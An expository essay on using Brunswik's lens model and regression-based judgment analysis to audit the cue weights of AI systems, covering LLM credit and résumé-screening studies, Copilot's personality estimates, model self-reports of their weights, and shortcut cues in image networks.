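When the models learned the bank's policy, their weight on the checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, on loan duration from 0.06 to 0.18, and on the amount of credit from 0.08 to 0.16. Among the protected attributes, the weight on foreign-worker status fell for four of the five models, for example from 0.15 to 0.03 for Claude Haiku, and stayed at 0.08 for Grok. The weight on sex and marital status hardly changed.

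Weller and Barkett interpret this as resistance, which may arise because training has taught the models that nationality and sex should not decide a loan. But the instructions also described low-weighted cues as weak indicators, so a model that followed them might concentrate on the strong cues and neglect the rest, protected or not. One way to test this is to look at housing, property and employment, legitimate cues that mattered to the bank about as much as the protected attributes did. If the models neglected those too, the neglect had nothing to do with ethics. Weller and Barkett don't report this comparison, but they name testing whether the resistance is confined to protected attributes as a priority for future work.

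The interpretation of the weights also depends on what the labels record. Weller and Barkett treat the labels as the bank's decisions, so their regression describes the bank's policy. If the labels instead record which borrowers repaid, the same regression describes the environment, and a weight on foreign-worker status would reflect the cue's validity as a predictor of repayment, not a loan officer's prejudice.

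In discussing their method, Weller and Barkett say that the weights capture "the actual cue-weighting function the model implements". Hoffman would have objected, and Weller and Barkett are more careful in their section on limitations, where they point out that the weights leave out uncoded cues and interactions between cues, that a different list of cues could change the conclusions, and that agreement on the weights is only a "proxy for equivalent decision processes". Two organisations are also too few to show which pattern is typical. In the credit study, the models performed so close to chance that the task may have been too hard for them, which would make the failure to steer them less informative.

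### Copilot reads LinkedIn

The court and credit studies measured accuracy against an organisation's record, whereas Härtel's *In the Blink of an AI* used test scores as an independent measure of the truth. Härtel gave Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, the LinkedIn profiles of 406 people and asked it to estimate their intelligence, narcissism and Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). He then compared the estimates with the test scores and with 32 coded cues from the profiles.

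Härtel submitted every profile to the language model twice. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its answers to the same question can differ, whereas a network that grades photographs normally gives the same answer to the same photograph. The two sets of estimates correlated at up to 0.81 for the more observable traits and as low as 0.31 for less visible ones. A judgment with a reliability of 0.31 can be expected to correlate with any cue, or with the truth, at no more than about 0.56, the square root of 0.31. Analysts should therefore ask a language model the same question at least twice before interpreting a low weight.

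Copilot's estimates correlated with the test scores at 0.24 for intelligence and 0.20 for both openness and extraversion, but were no better than chance for the less visible traits. The cue analysis suggests that the modest successes were real, because Copilot used information in the profiles somewhat consistently and was sensitive to some of the valid cues.

*LinkedIn, LinkedIn on the screen, who is the greatest and smartest ever* (Härtel, Schuler and Back, 2024) also studied 406 LinkedIn users, using 64 cues coded by three trained coders. Its judge was an elastic net, a relative of ridge regression that can set the weights of unhelpful cues to exactly zero. The elastic net predicted intelligence at 0.41 and narcissism at 0.35 for people whose scores were not in its training data. Useful cues included a long list of accomplishments for intelligence and a background picture for narcissism.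 The profiles therefore contained a good deal of information that Copilot missed, although the comparison is a little unfair because the elastic net was trained on other people's test scores and Copilot was not.

Human readers of LinkedIn profiles aren't much better than Copilot. *Personality perception based on LinkedIn profiles* reports that someone using a profile to pick the more extraverted of two people is 1.5 times as likely to be right as wrong, or right 60% of the time. If the scores follow a bell curve, Copilot's correlation of 0.20 corresponds to being right about 56% of the time. The two studies used different people and measures, so the four-point gap may mean nothing.

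Copilot also rated people too favourably, used only a narrow part of the scale, and gave estimates of supposedly separate traits that were hard to tell apart. Härtel found that it overgeneralized from cues as well. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, Copilot rated women as more open than men although their test scores did not differ. The lens model is good at exposing this kind of mistake, because it shows that gender had no validity but the answers varied with it. Copilot was not necessarily using gender itself, since women's and men's profiles may differ in wording or in the jobs they list.

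### Asking the judge

Judgment analysis infers a judge's weights because the judge may not be able to report them accurately. Hammond's clinicians couldn't, and the credit models don't seem much better. Weller and Barkett had the models label how important each cue was in each case. Claude Haiku labeled the importance of foreign-worker status "high" for 56.8% of the applicants, although its captured weight on that cue was a modest 0.15 before instruction and only 0.03 after.

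Some of this disagreement may arise because the label concerns one applicant, whereas a standardized weight depends on how much the cue varies among all applicants. If nearly all applicants have the same status, that cue can matter in principle but explain very little of the variation in answers. Even so, a lender who read only the labels would get a seriously distorted picture of what influenced Claude's decisions.

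Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, set up a cleaner test by setting the weights in advance. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. For example, Macbeth was shopping for a condo and Thor for a refrigerator. The options always differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. For each character, a computer drew five random weights between −100 and +100, and the character preferred whichever option had the higher weighted sum. Plunkett and colleagues then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 of each character's choices. The training examples did not include the weights.

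Next they captured the models' weights in the usual way, by collecting 50 new choices per character and fitting a logistic regression. The captured weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. This is reassuring for judgment analysis because the regression recovered most of a policy that the researchers had chosen themselves, with only ten cases per cue. The correlations are below 1 partly because the models learned the weights imperfectly and partly because 50 choices are too few to estimate them exactly, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

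Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, in fresh conversations where the models couldn't look back at their choices. The stated weights correlated with the weights captured from those choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the special training, the same models' stated weights showed almost no correlation (0.10 and −0.01), so general knowledge about condos can't explain the result. Still, at a correlation of 0.54, the stated weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the captured ones.

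Training the models on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest figure that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80. The training also raised the correlations for 100 new characters, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The models had learned no special weights for these characters and used their ordinary assumptions. This improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because ordinary assumptions are easier to guess. For example, most people like a large condo, and a model could report that preference without using any information about its own choices.

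Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. Training a model to choose in a certain way may also train it to describe itself that way, without introspection. A report that reliably matched the captured weights would be useful to an auditor either way. But the questions in these experiments named the five attributes, and the models only had to give a number for each. A dermatologist who didn't suspect that a model relied on the ruler wouldn't have thought to ask about it.

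## How the lens model equation splits accuracy into parts

Captured weights describe what a judge relies on, but they don't show how much that reliance helps or hurts. A dermatologist who learns that a network puts a heavy weight on rulers still needs to know how much of the network's accuracy comes from them, and whether that accuracy would hold at another clinic. The lens model equation helps by combining a regression that predicts the judge's answers with one that predicts the truth. Kaufmann and colleagues call it a powerful but underused method.

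The equation is

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

and its terms, all calculated over the same set of cases, are as follows:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ | Achievement | Correlation between the judge's answers and the criterion |
| Rₑ | Environmental predictability | Correlation between the criterion and a regression's prediction of it from the listed cues |
| Rₛ | Judge predictability | Correlation between the judge's answers and a regression's prediction of them from the same cues |
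| G | Matching | Correlation between those two predictions |
| C | Unmodelled agreement | Correlation between what the two predictions miss |

If C is zero, accuracy is the product of three numbers, so a low value of any one of them limits accuracy. The cues may predict the truth poorly (Rₑ), the judge's answers may follow the cues only loosely (Rₛ), or the judge may weigh the cues differently from the way the environment does (G). C measures agreement between the judge's answers and the truth that the listed cues can't explain. For example, a doctor might notice a kind of scaling that the analyst forgot to code, and give higher answers than the cues predict for lesions that are also malignant more often than the cues predict. Psychologists often call Rₛ "consistency", which is a better name when the judge is a person who answers differently on different days than when it is a network.

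Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published the first version of the equation in *Psychological Review* in 1964. The simpler version above came from their reviewer, Ledyard Tucker, a specialist in the statistics of psychological measurement. An obituary of Tucker in the Brunswik Society's *Newsletter 2004, Volume 19* quotes Hammond's account of what happened. Tucker had worked out the new version only to help the authors, but Hammond liked it so much that he urged the editor to publish the review. Tucker was astonished, because he had found nothing wrong with the manuscript, but he rewrote the review around the new term, G.

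### Where the equation comes from

The derivation needs only the definition of correlation and one property of regression. Put the criterion and the answers in standard units, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then split each into the part that the cues predict and a remainder:

criterion = P + U

answers = Q + V

P and Q are the predictions from the two regressions, and U and V are what the regressions miss. The correlation between criterion and answers is the average of their product, which multiplies out into four pieces:

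rₐ = average of PQ + average of PV + average of UQ + average of UV

The two middle pieces, known as the cross terms, are zero. Least-squares regression leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with every cue in the equation. If V still correlated with the ruler, for example, a small change to the ruler's weight would reduce the squared error, so the weights would not be the least-squares weights. Since P is a weighted sum of the same cues, V can't correlate with P either. The same argument shows that UQ is zero.

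That leaves PQ and UV. The average product of two quantities that each average zero is their correlation times their standard deviations. P has a standard deviation of Rₑ, because Rₑ² is the share of the criterion's variation that the cues account for. U accounts for the rest, so its standard deviation is √(1 − Rₑ²). Likewise, Q and V have standard deviations of Rₛ and √(1 − Rₛ²). Substituting these standard deviations gives the lens model equation.

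The argument depends on using the same cues in the regression that predicts malignancy and the one that predicts the network's answers. If an analyst leaves the ruler out of the first because it isn't medical evidence, but keeps it in the second, the remainder U could still correlate with the ruler, and the average of UQ need not be zero. Stewart (1976), in *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation*, extended the equation to judgment systems that don't rest on the same cues.

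### Logistic, ridge and cross-validated fits

The cross terms can also return when the analyst uses a method other than ordinary regression. Many of the criteria for networks are yes-or-no diagnoses, which call for logistic regression. A logistic fit leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with every cue, but its predicted probabilities aren't a weighted sum of the cues because they flatten out near 0 and 1, so the reason for dropping the cross terms no longer applies.

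In the 2004 Brunswik Society newsletter, Robert Hamm reports that the lens model did not "add up" for his yes-or-no data on 240 people. The criterion was whether each person had been screened for prostate cancer, and the judgment was whether they intended to be. The cross terms were negative when he converted the predictions to yes or no, but negligible when he kept them as probabilities, "which is good", he writes, "because they are so difficult to explain".

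A later Brunswik Society newsletter gives the general formula, which keeps all four parts and weights each by the standard deviations involved. In *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria*, Hamm and Yang (2017) applied several versions of the equation to nurses' judgments of which emergency patients were at risk. The logistic version explained slightly more of the nurses' accuracy than the linear one. They also found that for up to a quarter of participants, different methods picked out different cues as the most important. This is more worrying for anyone looking for a shortcut than a small change in G, because an analyst who finds the ruler ranked first by one method and third by another hasn't yet shown much about its importance.

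Ridge regression brings the cross terms back for a different reason. Because it shrinks the weights, some of each cue's effect stays in the remainder. In a linear ridge fit on n cases with standardized cues, the average of PV works out at

(λ / n) × (e₁s₁ + e₂s₂ + …)

where λ is the penalty in the judge's regression, the e's are the environment's weights and the s's are the judge's. This is positive when the two lists of weights broadly agree, and it shrinks as the number of cases grows.

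Cross-validation has a similar effect, because the remainder can correlate with the cues in the test cases. It is still worth doing when there are few cases, since overfitting would otherwise inflate Rₑ and Rₛ. The simplest safeguard is to calculate all four terms and check that they add up to rₐ. They must do so whatever the method, as long as each quantity is measured from its own average. If the cross terms are tiny, the analyst can go back to the two-term equation.

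### Two networks and a ruler

Suppose that two networks grade photographs from the same hospital archive, and that there are only two cues: how suspicious the lesion looks and whether there is a ruler. Both cues are in standard units and independent of each other, and C is zero. In the archive, the lesion's appearance has a validity of 0.5 and the ruler has a validity of 0.6.

One network, the ruler network, has a weight of 0.2 on the lesion and 0.9 on the ruler. The lesion network has these weights reversed.

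With independent cues, the environment's regression weights are the same as the validities, so

Rₑ = √(0.5² + 0.6²) = 0.78

For both networks,

Rₛ = √(0.2² + 0.9²) = 0.92

When C is zero, a judge's achievement is the sum of its cue weights, each multiplied by that cue's validity. The ruler network's achievement is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, and dividing by Rₑ × Rₛ gives a G of 0.89. The lesion network's achievement is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.57, with a G of 0.79. An auditor who had only the archive would prefer the ruler network, because it is more accurate and also seems to weigh the evidence more appropriately.

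Suppose both networks move, unchanged, to a clinic where rulers are just as common but staff put them down out of habit, whatever the lesion looks like. The ruler's validity is now 0 and the lesion's is still 0.5, so Rₑ falls to 0.5.

| Network | Weights (lesion, ruler) | G in archive | rₐ in archive | G in clinic | rₐ in clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler network | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
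| Lesion network | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Perfect match to the archive | 0.59, 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The last row shows a network whose weights are exactly proportional to the archive's validities, with the same Rₛ as the others. Training on the archive pushes the weights roughly toward this balance, since no other balance of the two cues would be as accurate there. At the clinic, this network does considerably worse than the lesion network, which looked like the worst of the three in the archive.

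High matching on training data can therefore be a sign of a shortcut. G measures agreement with an environment, and if rulers predict the outcome in that environment, a judge has to use them to match it. A G of 0.89 does not mean that the judge is 89% of the way to proper reasoning.

The example also shows that a drop in accuracy isn't enough to establish that a network uses a shortcut. The lesion network's achievement fell from 0.57 to 0.45, even though its matching, G, rose from 0.79 to 0.98. The whole drop came from Rₑ, because the clinic's photographs contain less information about malignancy than the archive's did. The ruler network faced the same drop in Rₑ, but its matching also fell sharply.

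To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs validities from the target environment. The auditor must code the cues in a sample of the clinic's photographs and find out which lesions were malignant, which could take months if it depends on biopsies or follow-up. Sometimes knowing how the clinic works is enough. If the staff put rulers down without looking at the lesion, the auditor can set the ruler's validity to zero without waiting for biopsies. The auditor can then multiply the captured weights by the clinic's validities to predict how a network will do there before anyone installs it. This prediction can justify running a proper test but can't replace it, because it assumes that the cues vary as much at the clinic as in the archive, that the weights carry over, and that C is still zero.

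The equation can't detect reliance on a cue that is the same in every case. Suppose a nurse at one clinic puts a ruler in every photograph. The lesion is then the only usable cue, so any network that gives it a positive weight has a G of exactly 1. If the rest of the ruler network's behaviour stayed the same, its achievement would be 0.23, more than twice what it was at the clinic where rulers appeared haphazardly. But the ruler would raise every one of its answers, and the network might call nearly every mole malignant. A shift that affects all the answers equally doesn't change the correlation, so an auditor also has to compare the average answer with the actual rate of malignancy, or count the false alarms.

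### Matching and the cosine

Weller and Barkett's court and credit studies compared lists of weights by their cosine, which is easier to calculate than G because it needs only the weights. In the ruler example the two measures are the same. They usually differ when cues overlap, as a formula for two standardized cues shows:

G = [e₁s₁ + e₂s₂ + r₁₂ × (e₁s₂ + e₂s₁)] / (Rₑ × Rₛ)

where Rₑ = √(e₁² + e₂² + 2r₁₂e₁e₂), and Rₛ has the same form with the judge's weights. If r₁₂, the correlation between the cues, is zero, everything multiplied by it disappears and what remains is the cosine. Castellan (1973), in *Comments on the “Lens Model” Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks*, sets out the linear lens model in matrix notation without standardizing the variables, which is the convenient form for longer lists of cues.

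Suppose that irregular borders and uneven colour correlate at 0.8, that malignancy depends only on the border, and that a judge uses only the colour. The cosine between the two lists of weights is 0 because they give weight to different cues, but G is 0.8 because predictions based on colour correlate at 0.8 with predictions based on the border.

The cosine can also be higher than G. Suppose that long, narrow lesions are dangerous, so the environment's weights are 1 on length and −1 on breadth, and that length and breadth correlate at 0.9. A judge with weights of 1 and −0.5 has a cosine of 0.95 with the environment but a G of only 0.57. Long lesions also tend to be broad, and the judge doesn't subtract enough for breadth, so the answers partly track size instead of shape.

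The cosine also depends on the units of the cues. Suppose each millimetre of width adds 0.3 to the environment's prediction and the ruler adds nothing, while the judge adds 0.1 per millimetre and 1 for a ruler. The cosine is 0.10. If we measure width in centimetres, the weights on width become 3 and 1, and the cosine rises to 0.71, though neither the judge nor the lesions have changed. G stays the same because it compares predictions, which don't depend on the units. Standardizing the cues, as Weller and Barkett did, removes this problem but not the one caused by overlap. Their 45 court features presumably overlapped, so their cosines aren't exactly values of G.

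When testing for a shortcut, it seems sensible to calculate both G and the cosine. With standardized cues, the cosine is what G would be if the weights stayed the same but the cues became independent. If G is high in the archive and the cosine is low, much of the match depends on correlations between cues in the archive, and the match may not last if those correlations disappear.

Overlap among cues can also guarantee a high G. If every pair of cues correlates at 0.6 or more, and all the weights on both sides are positive, G can't be lower than 0.6, even if the judge chose the weights at random.

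### What the equation found in people

Karelaia and Hogarth pooled five decades of studies that had applied the equation to people. Their working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), covers 259 task environments from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. The journal version (2008) covers 249 environments from 86 papers. The averages here come from the working paper, so they may differ a little from the final ones.

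*A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* (Kaufmann and Athanasou, 2009) pooled 29 studies with 1,032 people and 43 tasks. Mean achievement was 0.42 overall and ranged from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in a mixed group of other professions.

Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann later covered 31 studies in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013) and estimated what the values would have been without measurement error and some other flaws in the studies.

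| | Karelaia and Hogarth | Kaufmann and colleagues, before correction | Kaufmann and colleagues, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement (rₐ) | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Matching (G) | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Judge predictability (Rₛ) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Environmental predictability (Rₑ) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Unmodelled agreement (C) | 0.05 | – | – |

The corrected figures may be slightly too high. For one group, students making judgments about education, the correction raised Rₛ above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

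Most of the gap between 0.55 and 0.39 probably comes from the choice of studies. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann left out experiments in which people received feedback or could learn the task as they went along, while Karelaia and Hogarth included them. In environments without such learning, Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean achievement of 0.44 and a mean matching of 0.70, much closer to the other figures.

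Accuracy varied widely between the studies behind these averages. In the 2013 analysis, weather forecasters' temperature predictions correlated at 0.96 with the actual temperatures. Three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from 193 biopsy slides, and their ratings correlated at −0.001 with the patients' survival.

In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, achievement correlated at 0.77 with matching, 0.52 with judge predictability and 0.40 with environmental predictability. Some correlation is unavoidable because these three terms make up achievement in the equation. Still, people's accuracy seems to have depended more on how they weighed the cues than on how predictable the task was.

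People's inconsistency also lowered their accuracy. The product G × Rₑ gives the accuracy of a judge who applied the same weights with perfect consistency, and it averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people. Researchers use the term "bootstrapping" for replacing a judge with a regression on that judge's own answers. Bootstrapping wouldn't remove a shortcut, because the regression keeps the judge's weights. A bootstrapped version of the ruler network would score 0.69 in the archive and 0.11 at the clinic with haphazard rulers.

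The human average for G is a poor benchmark for networks because G varies too much with the number of cues. Mean G was 0.88 in environments with two or three cues and 0.71 in those with more, and an audit of a network might easily list 20. Castellan had also warned that mathematical constraints limit what a high G means. Karelaia and Hogarth saw little sign of this in their data, but they point out that most of their studies used only two or three cues, often uncorrelated ones. Photographs of skin lesions probably contain more cues than that, and those cues are probably correlated.

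The results on learning are perhaps the most relevant to networks. Mean matching was 0.85 in environments where people could learn over repeated trials and 0.70 where they couldn't, and learning still improved matching after Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for how predictable the tasks were. They found no evidence that telling people the right answer after each case helped. Information about how the cues related to the criterion did help, and Weller and Barkett gave their language models the same kind of information. A network that learns from labelled photographs gets only the right answers, which can't show it that rulers won't matter at the next clinic.

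The human studies also don't show whether good matching persists after such a move. The equation requires the validities and the judgments to come from the same cases, so a high G means that people had adapted to that particular task, including any coincidences in it.

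## When the valid cue and the shortcut occur together

The two networks in the ruler example had known weights. In practice, an analyst has to estimate the weights from a network's answers, and the estimation can fail completely when the shortcut and the valid cue always occur together.

Suppose that in some archive every suspicious-looking lesion has a ruler beside it and no other lesion does. In standard units, the two cues are then the same list of numbers. If a network's answers equal 0.9 times that list, all of these equations fit them perfectly:

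answer = 0.9 × lesion + 0 × ruler

answer = 0 × lesion + 0.9 × ruler

answer = 0.45 × lesion + 0.45 × ruler

answer = 2 × lesion − 1.1 × ruler

The answers show only that the two weights add up to 0.9, so ordinary regression has no single solution. Ridge regression gives one, a slightly shrunken even split, but only because its penalty is smallest when the weight is divided equally between identical cues. It would give the same result whether the network ignored the lesion or the ruler.

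Statisticians call overlap between cues collinearity. When it is less than perfect, regression does have a single solution, but an imprecise one. With two cues that correlate at r, the standard error of each weight is

1 / √(1 − r²)

times what it would be if the cues were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.95, that is 3.2 times. Williams, in *Multicollinearity*, a set of course notes, works through an example with 100 cases and two cues that correlate at 0.95 with each other and almost equally with the outcome, at 0.24 and 0.25. The regression gives them standardized weights of 0.03 and 0.23. Neither weight is distinguishable from zero, and changing one or two cases could reverse them. Yet when Williams adds the two cues together and uses the sum as a single cue, it clearly predicts the outcome. In the same way, a regression might show that a network uses the lesion or the ruler without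 showing which.

O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, points out that a large sample can make up for any collinearity short of perfect. A correlation of 0.95 between two cues requires about ten times as many cases as uncorrelated cues would need, which is manageable if the judge is a network and the budget covers coding the photographs.

The extra photographs may not be typical, though. If half the photographs have a ruler and half the lesions look suspicious, a correlation of 0.95 means that the two cues disagree in only 25 photographs out of 1,000. The regression's only evidence about which cue the network uses comes from those 25. They may be unusual in other ways too. For example, the lesion may be on an eyelid, where a ruler doesn't fit.

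Shortcuts tend to arise in just this situation. The shortcut cue and the proper cue both go with the criterion in training, so they usually go with each other. If their validities are a and b, the correlation between them can't be lower than

a × b − √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

Cues with validities of 0.5 and 0.6, as in the ruler example, can be independent. If both validities are 0.9, the cues must correlate at 0.62 or more, and if both are perfect, at 1. The more valid the two cues are in training, the harder it is to tell from a regression on the training cases which one the network uses.

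### Brunswik's objection to separating the cues

Brunswik objected to the obvious remedy, which is to construct cases in which the cues don't go together. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, explain that he found two faults in the experiments of his time. One was that some experiments "tied" variables together. In one standard task, people judged the sizes of objects that were all at the same distance. A larger object therefore always cast a larger image on the retina, and nobody could tell whether people were responding to the size of the object or the size of the image.

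Other experiments "untied" variables that normally occur together. A factorial design presents every combination of cue values equally often, so the cues are uncorrelated. This is ideal for regression, but some of the combinations may never occur outside the laboratory. Brunswik compared an experiment of this kind to "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality". He thought that people adapt to the way cues normally occur together, and that an experiment that removes this pattern changes the behaviour it was meant to study.

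Brunswik's alternative was representative design. In a 1944 study, an experimenter followed a student around for four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This gave 180 situations in which the variables kept their natural correlations. Brunswik proposed to separate the variables statistically afterwards, but this fails when two cues almost always coincide.

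Even Brunswik's followers mostly gave up on representative design when they made up their own cases. Dhami and colleagues found 42 studies with made-up cases by researchers in his tradition. Of these, 33 used a factorial design, and none of the 33 removed the unrealistic combinations of cues.

It is unclear how much this affects the captured weights. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared the two kinds of design, with mixed results. In one, seven livestock experts rated the breeding quality of pigs. They seemed to use 9 to 11 cues when the pigs were made-up combinations on paper, but fewer than 3 when they judged photographs of real pigs. This is weak support for Brunswik, because there were only 8 photographs and the researchers counted a cue as used only if its weight was statistically significant. With 8 cases and 11 overlapping cues, hardly any weight could have passed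 that test, however many cues the experts used.

In another study, business students rated how likely they were to buy cars. Two cues received different weights under the two designs, but both sets of weights predicted the students' ratings of other cars equally well. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the weights are right.

### Editing the photographs

With a network, an auditor can largely keep the natural variety of lesions and still separate the ruler from the lesion. The auditor samples photographs from the archive or the clinic, as Brunswik wanted, and makes a copy of each that differs only in whether there is a ruler. Every lesion then appears once with the ruler and once without, so the ruler is no longer associated with any kind of lesion. A dermatologist would probably recognise the second picture and try to be consistent, but a trained network keeps no memory of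 the first and can grade as many copies as the auditor makes. Winkler and colleagues used this design when they added scale bars to images of moles, which is why 130 lesions were enough to show such a large effect.

Brunswik's worry still partly applies. If no harmless mole in the archive was photographed with a ruler, then a picture of a harmless mole with a ruler is unlike anything the network was trained on. The network's answer still shows how it treats such a picture, which is important if the clinic will produce them, but it is weaker evidence about how the network handles ordinary photographs from the archive.

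The editing can also leave traces, such as an unnaturally sharp edge around the ruler, and the network may be reacting to those. Nauta and colleagues controlled for this by repeating their patch test on a network trained without patches. A check that takes less work is to paste in something irrelevant of the same size and see how much more the ruler changes the answer.

### Equally good cues

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, controlled the training as well as the test to find out which cue a network picks up when several are equally valid. They used simple pictures that varied in shape (triangle, square or ellipse), colour, size and orientation. In the training pictures, all four cues changed together, so any one of them was enough to get every label right.

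Scimeca and colleagues then tested the networks on pictures with all combinations of the cues. Suppose that in training the small shapes had label 1, the triangles label 2 and the blue shapes label 3. The label a network gives to a small blue triangle then shows whether it is relying on size, shape or colour. They scored each network's answers once for each cue, as if that cue were the correct one. With three labels, a network that relied entirely on colour would score 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues.

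That is nearly what happened when three quite different kinds of network were each trained ten times from different random starting points. Colour scored close to 100% for all three. The other cues were at chance for two of the networks, but the third, a convolutional network called ResNet20, also picked up a little of the size, shape and orientation.

In a second experiment, on photographs of faces, the cues were ethnicity, gender and age. No single cue dominated, but the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The three cues together didn't fully explain the networks' training accuracy, so the networks probably also used something that nobody had labelled.

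In lens-model terms, the cues were equally valid, but the networks used them very unequally. Scimeca and colleagues attribute this to the cues' complexity, which they estimated by finding the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn to sort the pictures by each cue with under 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. None of the networks they tried was large enough for orientation, which needed more than 273,000.

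Scimeca and colleagues draw on a theory that a network whose adjustable numbers are set at random is far more likely to compute a simple rule than a complicated one, so simple rules take up more of the space that training searches. To check this, they disturbed the adjustable numbers of networks that already relied on a particular cue, then trained them again on the ambiguous pictures. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after a large disturbance, while those that had relied on other cues drifted towards colour.

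The explanation is plausible but slightly circular. The complexity measure uses ResNet20 itself, so "simple" comes close to meaning "easy for this sort of network to learn". The ranking was also tested on only four cues. If the explanation holds, a network trained on the dermatology archive could come to rely on a ruler even if an irregular border were just as valid, because the ruler's straight edges and evenly spaced marks are presumably easier to detect.

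### Shape against texture

The best-known experiment with conflicting cues is older. In 2018, Geirhos and another group of colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of objects and animals. In ordinary photographs, an elephant's outline and its wrinkled skin occur together, so a network can use either. Geirhos's group used software to give the shape of one thing the texture of another. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe the resulting test, which has 1,280 images in 16 categories. Its score, called shape bias, is

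answers matching the shape / (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture)

The convolutional networks relied mostly on texture, while people relied mostly on shape. This result became a standard example of how differently networks and people see, but later work has found serious problems with the images and the score.

The shape bias score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. As Kim and colleagues point out, a network that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time has the same shape bias as one that gets them right 80% and 20% of the time. This matters because networks often match neither cue in these pictures. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet networks choose from all their categories, the answers matched the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. People often disagreed about the textures too. In one image, which combines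 the shape of a keyboard with the texture of an elephant, the keyboard is unrecognisable.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the software gave texture an advantage by spreading it over the background as well as the object. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

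Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They smoothed away the texture, or cut the picture into squares and shuffled them. A coarse grid breaks up the overall shape, and a fine one also destroys local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. ResNet50, an older-style convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without the overall shape. Without local shapes it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%.

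A conflict image shows which cue the judge follows when the cues point to different answers, whereas removing a cue shows how much the judge's accuracy depends on it. A network could follow texture in a conflict image and still classify images accurately when texture is removed.

More recent networks lose less accuracy when local shapes are removed. The same ResNet50 design kept 62% of its accuracy when trained with modern methods, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the dependence on local shape comes largely from training rather than design. However, modern training often includes distorted pictures, so these networks may just be better at handling strange images in general. Training with language also seems to help. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on images together with text came closest to people, and *Language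 Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language-guided networks relied more on shape and much less on texture in another set of conflict images.

### Changing one thing in a résumé

Text is easier to edit than a photograph, because adding a qualification to a résumé leaves no sharp edges. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, edited résumés to test whether language models respond to what matters for a job and ignore what doesn't. They had two language models write résumés that met exactly the requirements stated in 186 real job advertisements. To make a better or worse candidate, they added one to three preferred qualifications or removed one to three required ones. To make equally good candidates, they reworded the résumé and added signs of race and gender, such as a name or an award from a professional association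 for Black women.

They then gave the résumés in pairs to nine models from 2024 and 2025. The right response was to pick the better candidate if there was one, and otherwise to decline to choose. These are the results of five of the models for software engineering jobs:

| Model | Picked the better candidate | Declined to choose between equals | Picked the better candidate, real résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
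| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% | 43% |

The first two columns need to be read together. Gemma's result is excellent in the first and poor in the second, because it still picked somebody in 63% of the pairs where the candidates were equal. Llama 3.3 70B rarely chose between equal candidates, but it also often declined to choose when one was clearly better, so its 96% partly reflects a general tendency not to choose. An audit that changed only the irrelevant cues would have rated Llama as one of the best models.

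Favouring one group across many pairs of equal candidates is better evidence that a model used race or gender than a single choice is. In a single choice, the model might have preferred one candidate's wording. When Castleman and colleagues made the models choose, several favoured one group, and they picked White men least often. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between the groups.

The last column shows results for anonymized résumés that people had posted on Reddit. Across all nine models, the share of correct choices was 9 percentage points lower than for the artificial résumés. Brunswik would have expected a difference like this between artificial and real cases. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same, so the artificial résumés showed fairly well which models were better, but they overstated how good the models were.

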